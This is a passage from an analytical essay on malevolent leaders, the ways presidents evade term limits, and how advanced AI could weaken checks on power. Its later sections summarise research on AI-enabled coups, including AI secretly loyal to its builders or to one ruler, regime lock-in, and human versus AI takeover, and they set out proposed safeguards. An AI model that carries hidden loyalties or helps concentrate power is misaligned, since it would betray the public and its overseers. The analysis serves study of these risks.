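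Removal by the party is well suited to malevolent leaders because colleagues who have seen a leader's conduct up close can act on it without proving a crime. But they usually act because they fear losing the next election, so a cruel leader who stays popular may be safe. A leader who controls the choice of candidates can also fill the party with loyalists. Party rules matter too, and the same reader thought that Labour members of parliament had less power over their leader than Conservative members had over theirs.

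Parliamentary systems make leaders easier to remove, but they can also constrain them less than presidential systems do. A prime minister whose party holds a majority already controls the legislature, so the legislature restrains such a leader only if the party is willing to rebel. A president may face a legislature that the other party controls.

### What term limits achieve

Term limits remove a leader without anyone having to judge that person's character. They also apply to charming and popular leaders, which matters because elections favour incumbents. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) cites research on Latin America in which incumbency was the strongest predictor of a candidate's margin of victory.

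As an illustration, suppose that each new leader has a 5% chance of being malevolent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one malevolent leader among *n* is then 1 − 0.95^*n*. Over a century, short and long terms compare as follows:

| | 20 leaders, 5 years each | 5 leaders, 20 years each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one malevolent leader | 64% | 23% |
| Expected years under malevolent leaders | 5 | 5 |
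| Average years under them in a century that has any | 7.8 | 22 |

Shorter terms make spells of malevolent rule shorter but more frequent, so they do not reduce the expected total time under such rule. They do reduce expected harm if harm grows faster than time in office, for instance because a leader needs years to replace judges and generals with loyalists. If harm rises with the square of the time served, making terms four times as long makes the expected harm over a century four times as great.

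Term limits also help if malevolent leaders stay in power longer than others. Suppose one leader in 20 is malevolent, and that without limits malevolent leaders stay for 20 years and ordinary leaders for five. Malevolent leaders would then rule for about 17 years in every 100. A five-year limit that everyone obeyed would reduce this to five years in every 100.

The evidence for the first condition is mixed. Jones and Olken found that how long a leader had served did not predict how economic growth changed after the leader's death, even in autocracies. Their finding covers leaders in general and is weak evidence about cruel ones, who may do most harm once nobody around them dares object. The second condition is plausible, since people who badly want power presumably resist giving it up, but nobody seems to have measured it.

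Rotation alone does not protect against a single irreversible act. If a malevolent leader would start a nuclear war in their first year, the country with 20 leaders is in more danger than the country with five. If the chance of such an act is instead small and constant in each year of malevolent rule, the two countries are about equally exposed. Only constraints or better selection reduce the risk of an irreversible act.

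### How leaders get past term limits

Term limits help only if leaders obey them, and leaders can evade them by changing, reinterpreting or ignoring the rules. Versteeg and colleagues followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay in power, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts succeeded.

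None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. They used five methods, sometimes in combination:

| Method | What the president does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes the limit in the constitution | 40% of attempts failed |
| New constitution | Argues that earlier terms no longer count | Every attempt succeeded |
| Court ruling | Has judges interpret the limit away | One attempt failed |
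| Delayed election | Cites instability to postpone the vote | About two-thirds succeeded |
| Controlled successor | Governs through a loyal replacement | Two-thirds failed |

Vladimir Putin used the last method successfully when Dmitry Medvedev took his place as Russia's president. Amendment was by far the most common method, and Versteeg and colleagues suggest that it often fails because its visibility gives opponents something to organise against.

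Courts were a weak defence against presidents trying to outstay their term limits. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court halted an attempt, when it stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Niger's court tried to stop one but failed. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president to stay. Most failed attempts met widespread popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso and Paraguay, where protesters set fire to the legislature. Protest on that scale depends partly on soldiers and police being unwilling to shoot, and automated forces could remove that check.

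Leaders still commonly change the rules to stay in power. Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) counts at least 36 countries whose current heads of state have done so or benefited from such changes. In 2025 alone, six presidents, five in Africa and one in El Salvador, cleared the way to extend their rule. Uganda's Yoweri Museveni, who complained in 1986 about African leaders who stay in power too long, was still president 40 years later.

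More than 85% of the presidents seeking to prolong their rule govern countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, rates Not Free. The rest govern Partly Free countries. Freedom House credits democratic checks and balances with preventing leaders elsewhere from evading term limits. That probably explains part of the pattern, but leaders who stay on also tend to make their countries less free. Either way, term limits are least reliable where a malevolent leader faces the fewest other obstacles.

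After Mao's rule, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues designed rules to prevent another dictator in China, as Susan Shirk (2018) describes in *China in Xi's "New Era"*. Deng, whom Mao had twice purged, blamed the disasters of that period on the concentration of power rather than on Mao's character. The reformers introduced fixed terms, term limits and a retirement age, and moved some authority from the Communist Party to government agencies. When Jiang Zemin retired as party leader in 2002, he became the first communist ruler to leave office without dying or falling to a coup. Hu Jintao followed his example a decade later.

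China's rules on succession and term limits had worked for two leaders who were willing to follow them. Xi Jinping declined to promote a successor in 2017, and in March 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. China had no independent court, opposition party or free press to defend those rules against a stronger leader who wanted to stay.

### Whether checks are getting weaker

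In established democracies, a more immediate worry than a president for life is that one leader expands the powers of the office and the next inherits them. The political scientist Fukuyama (2026) argues in *What Will Come of Trump's Radical Remaking of the Presidency?* that this is happening in the United States. He lists presidential actions that bypassed Congress, including closing agencies it had created, withholding money it had approved, and starting a major war without its authorisation.

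Lower courts blocked many of Trump's initiatives, and the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he imposed under emergency powers and his order ending birthright citizenship. But in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss members of independent regulatory boards. It made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Fukuyama objects to the ruling mainly because he thinks a modern government needs independent experts. The ruling also weakens a check on a malevolent president, since officials find it harder to refuse a president who can fire them.

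Weyland (2024) is more optimistic in *Why Democracy Survives Populism*, finding that only seven of 40 populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020 led to authoritarian rule. In *Populism's Threat to Democracy*, Weyland argues that populists destroy democracy only when institutions are weak and there is also either a severe crisis that the leader can resolve or an extraordinary economic windfall. If so, strong institutions would be enough to protect a country even in a crisis.

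A risk of seven in 40 is reassuring for any single populist government but less so over time. If each government carried that risk independently, a country that had four of them would have a better than even chance of losing its democracy. Weyland's cases also end before Trump's second term, and populist leaders are not necessarily malevolent.

Fukuyama and Weyland can both be right, because Weyland counts democracies that collapse, while Fukuyama describes powers that outlast the president who claimed them even if democracy survives. In *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, Kaufman takes a position between them, seeing important obstacles to authoritarian rule in the country but considering it a serious possibility.

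The latest V-Dem figures further support Fukuyama's concern. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, home to 41% of the world's population, and 18 that were becoming more democratic. In 2005, 12 were becoming more autocratic and 27 more democratic. In the United States, their index of how far the legislature constrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, the lowest level in over a century. The index for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. These scores summarise expert judgments, which the experts' political views may affect, but the size of the legislative drop is hard to explain by bias alone.

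V-Dem's scores for American elections stayed stable, partly because its researchers reassess them only in election years. Fair elections let voters remove a leader even after other checks have weakened. Brazilian voters replaced Jair Bolsonaro in 2022, and courts later barred him from office and convicted him over an attempted coup. Polish voters ended eight years of increasingly autocratic government in 2023, though Poland's democracy score in 2025 was still below its 2015 level. Zambian voters replaced an autocratic president in 2021, but by 2025 the new government's attacks on rights had made the country an autocracy again.

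Nord and colleagues describe the American midterm elections of 2026 as decisive. Midterms can strengthen the checks on a president who remains in office, because a Congress led by the other party has more reason to investigate the president and withhold money. But Congress cannot restore the independence of regulatory boards by ordinary law, because the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* rests on the Constitution.

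## How advanced AI raises the stakes and weakens the checks

A president who can fire officials at will still needs replacements to do the work. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limits of this kind held back earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes them. Even without courts or elections to restrain them, dictators have been limited by their need for many people's cooperation, their mortality, and foreign rivals.

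### Dependence on other people

Even a dictator relies on supporters who run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that this protection would disappear if AI that obeyed the dictator could do the supporters' jobs. Soldiers refused to fire on crowds in 1917 and 1989, but a force of drones and robots would obey the order.

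Rulers also depend on ordinary people, who pay taxes and keep the economy running. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states and economies have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt. They think this could happen without anyone planning it, as companies and governments replace people with cheaper machines. A malevolent leader who came to power later would then face fewer obstacles, because many of the old ones would be gone.

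### Death and succession

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Deng Xiaoping could write rules against one-man rule only because Mao was gone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list ageing and death among the things that have made past regimes unstable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can.)

Faster medical research might let a ruler live much longer. A ruler's values could also outlast the ruler. Founders have always left writings, but writing holds relatively little information and successors can reinterpret it. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, AGI could preserve entire minds, including human minds if mind uploading becomes possible.

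MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a simpler method that does not require uploading. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never drifted. Copying software exactly is easy, but the argument assumes that someone has solved the harder problem of building a model that reliably does what the ruler intends, including in situations nobody foresaw.

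### Outside rivals

Foreign armies ended the rule of Hitler and Pol Pot. Power is still spread widely enough for countries to check each other. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

AI could upset this balance by making growth accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the effect with two economies on the same growth path, one of which has a head start. Under ordinary exponential growth, the leader stays ahead by a constant ratio. But suppose that growth itself speeds up, so that the size of an economy at time *t* is *e*^(*t*²). An economy that is one unit of time ahead is then larger by a factor of

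*e*^((*t*+1)²) / *e*^(*t*²) = *e*^(2*t*+1),

which is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2. The leader pulls away without doing anything better than its rival.

This toy model leaves out imitation, which has often helped followers catch up. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) says the leading AI companies are still within a few months of each other. But a short lead could matter much more during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research.

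Rival states could also disappear by agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that major powers might accept a stronger global government to manage dangerous technologies and avoid an arms race. Such a government might prevent a war, but if a malevolent person later took control of it, no other state would be left to intervene.

### How lock-in would work

Finnveden and colleagues divide the case for lock-in into three claims. A regime could preserve a detailed description of its values without errors, because computers can store many copies and correct any that degrade. AGI systems could then pursue those values competently. Finally, a regime with overwhelming economic and military power could prevent rebellions and invasions. They conclude that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military powers could last for millions of years.

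That claim is about what is feasible, and it applies to good values as well as bad ones. The same methods could entrench a constitution that protects everyone's rights.

Lock-in makes the risk from institutional failures accumulate. Suppose each new leader has a 5% chance of being malevolent, and a malevolent leader has a 20% chance of entrenching their rule forever. Each change of leader then carries a 1% risk of permanent tyranny. The cumulative risk reaches 18% after 20 leaders and 63% after 100. Without lock-in, the country would recover from each malevolent leader.

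MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even if a successful revolution against such a regime remained possible but very unlikely, humanity would still have lost most of the value it could expect from the future.

Institutions may also have little time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of change, but elections and court cases would not speed up to match. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

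*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. A reader asked whether several entrenched powers with conflicting values would keep fighting, so that natural selection would keep changing the world. This is a good objection to lock-in if power remains divided, but it is weaker if one power dominates or if rivals use AI to bind themselves to a permanent treaty, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible.

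### How a small group could take power

In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought identify three main risk factors. One is AI loyal to a single leader. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with systems that obey that person instead of the law. This is the most direct threat to a democracy that has elected a malevolent leader, because the leader already has legal authority over the army and civil service.

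Another risk factor is hidden loyalty. The people who build or modify an AI system might make it secretly serve them while it appears to follow the rules. Many copies of the system would share that loyalty, so the conspirators would not have to recruit people one at a time and risk one of them talking.

The report also warns that if only a few people can use the most powerful AI systems, they may gain an advantage in strategy, persuasion or weapons development that nobody else can match. Courts and legislatures would still have their legal powers but might not understand what was happening in time to use them.

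In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar stressed slower routes to concentrated power. Wealth and influence might gradually collect in a few hands without a coup, leaving opponents no single moment to resist.

### Who would seize power

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that people willing to take over the world are more likely than others to have dark triad traits. No one has tested this directly, but it fits the evidence that people with these traits want power more. In the earlier illustration for elected leaders, malevolent people were three times as likely as others to reach power and made up 12.4% of leaders. If they were twenty times as likely, they would make up about 49%.

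Technology could strengthen this selection. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a group that values many people's lives, including its own members', cannot credibly threaten to destroy them. New weapons suited to blackmail would therefore favour callous and reckless groups.

Davidson also compares a human takeover with an AI takeover and tentatively concludes that the AI takeover would be less bad. Davidson argues that current AI systems seem kinder and more honest than most people because developers reward them for it, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. But the relevant comparison is between the humans and the AI systems that would actually seize power. An AI takeover would mean that training had failed, either completely or by producing decent values without a strong enough aversion to seizing power. A human takeover would probably involve someone unusually self-obsessed, who might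 also be vengeful or sadistic.

Davidson gives several reasons to doubt this conclusion. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, which could produce AI that fills the future with things of no value to anyone. People with dark traits often behave badly to get something, so a ruler who already had everything might behave better.

The comparison depends on guesses about the values of systems that don't exist yet. It is more persuasive about s-risks than about existential risks in general. Either kind of takeover could permanently deprive humanity of a good future, but a sadistic ruler would want to cause suffering for its own sake.

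### How likely such a takeover is

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a Forethought newsletter article by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), gives the most detailed recent estimates. It puts the chance that a group of fewer than 25 people gains control of the future at roughly 23%, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and reliably carries out its controllers' intentions.

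Heads of government are involved in most of this risk. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy allying with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it.

These figures are the judgements of one person, nonplus, who describes them as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. They do not include how often the people in control would be malevolent. If one person dominated each group, the two selection effects above would put the chance of malevolent control at about 3% or 11%, under the same assumptions about AI.

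### Governments and companies as checks on each other

If governments are the main check on AI companies, giving them more power over those companies is a natural response, but it could also strengthen the head of government, because the agencies that can act quickly usually answer to that person. A president who could direct the leading AI company would be well placed to take the largest route to power that starts in a democracy.

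Leaving companies alone has dangers too. Cotra expects every country's military eventually to depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. A company that supplied such systems, or had much better ones than its competitors, could then be hard for its own government to control.

Recent American policy shows both problems. In June 2026, an export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. On September 29, leading AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on internal controls. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The executive branch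 can thus cut off access to a company's models, while outsiders can do little to check either the company or the president's dealings with it.

Companies can also have their own checks. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its board of directors. Such a body can restrain a reckless chief executive only if its members are independent and willing to act. It would do little to stop a government from taking over the company's systems.

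### Where automated autocracy could fail

Autocrats have long had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones. A talented general wins wars but is well placed to lead a coup, so many dictators prefer mediocre subordinates and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument made with security expert Bruce Schneier that rulers can use AI to escape this choice, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

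China has tried the first approach. A system called Zero Trust compared records across more than 150 government databases and singled out 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Replacing officials with AI would remove people who could apply such pressure. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its news anchors are not real people. An artificial anchor will never protest against a war on air, as a Russian television employee did in 2022. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of its federal government operations within two years.

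Gunitsky and Schneier argue that a ruler who automates the state becomes dependent on the engineers who maintain it. They influence what information the ruler receives, and the ruler cannot easily judge their work. During a revolt, they could side with a challenger and let warnings arrive too late. Russia seems to take this dependence seriously, since it exempted IT workers from the 2022 mobilisation.

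Most autocracies also have to rent advanced AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's giant new data centre, which gives the American government leverage over the UAE. This dependence does not restrain a malevolent leader of the country that controls the supply. Reliance on engineers is a more general check, but it weakens as AI becomes able to maintain itself. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects fully autonomous systems soon.

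*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) identifies a different weakness. A system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for calling someone a risk. A high threshold misses real threats, but lowering it to catch more opponents also catches more innocent people, which can provoke a backlash.

The problem is severe because serious plotters are rare. Imagine a country of 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are plotting against the government:

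| Threshold | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: flags 99% of plotters and 1% of others | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| High: flags 70% of plotters and 0.1% of others | 700 | 300 | 9,999 |

Even with the high threshold, more than nine in ten of the people flagged are innocent. Better data would reduce both kinds of error, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no improvement will remove the tradeoff, partly because citizens adapt and officials manipulate the numbers. They describe China as swinging between tight control and sudden relaxation. Their main example is the end of its zero-covid policy in December 2022, shortly after nationwide protests. A powerful surveillance state did retreat from a backlash in that case, but the protesters objected to lockdowns, not to mistaken predictions about dissidents.

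False alarms restrain only rulers who have reason to fear the people wrongly accused. Stalin stayed in power even though his Great Terror targeted huge numbers of innocent people. A malevolent leader with an automated police force could set the threshold for suspicion very low and ignore the resulting anger. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that existing surveillance has already made anonymous organising significantly harder for dissidents. The weaknesses of authoritarian AI are therefore most useful as a safeguard while rulers still depend on human soldiers and officials.

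### Proposed safeguards

The 2025 coup report and related work propose several safeguards, including rules on legitimate government use of AI. A law could forbid systems that serve a leader's personal or party interests and require military AI to follow the constitution. Such rules would make it harder to quietly replace independent officials with obedient AI systems, and would give courts and the public a clear violation to object to. But a legislature that supports the leader could repeal them, and friendly judges could interpret them away, as some judges have done with term limits. Rules also need an enforcer outside the executive branch, which the September 2026 commitment lacks.

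A second proposal is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, which would partly replace the check provided by officials and soldiers who refuse them. If a president told automated forces to arrest the opposition or prevent an election, they would decline to help. This safeguard depends on the law, and a leader who has already captured the courts may be able to make the order legal. Anyone who could retrain or replace the system could remove the refusal, and a hidden loyalty in the system could bypass it. Developers would also gain political influence by deciding how the system interprets the law, so outsiders would need to inspect the instructions developers give it and test how it behaves.

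Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A legislature with its own systems could check the executive's AI for hidden loyalties and understand complicated plans in time to block them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a similar arrangement between countries, with data centres and the chip industry spread across democracies. Sharing would make exclusive access less likely, but would also give more people the chance to steal or misuse dangerous systems. The executive could end the sharing by withholding the newest models on security grounds, or a company could end it by cutting off a customer. Sharing would also achieve little if a party loyal to the leader controlled every branch.

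Timing affects all of these proposals. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people make them before an intelligence explosion. Politicians and companies have more reason to accept limits while they do not know who will end up ahead. Whoever gains a decisive lead would have to give up power voluntarily, which a malevolent leader is especially unlikely to do.
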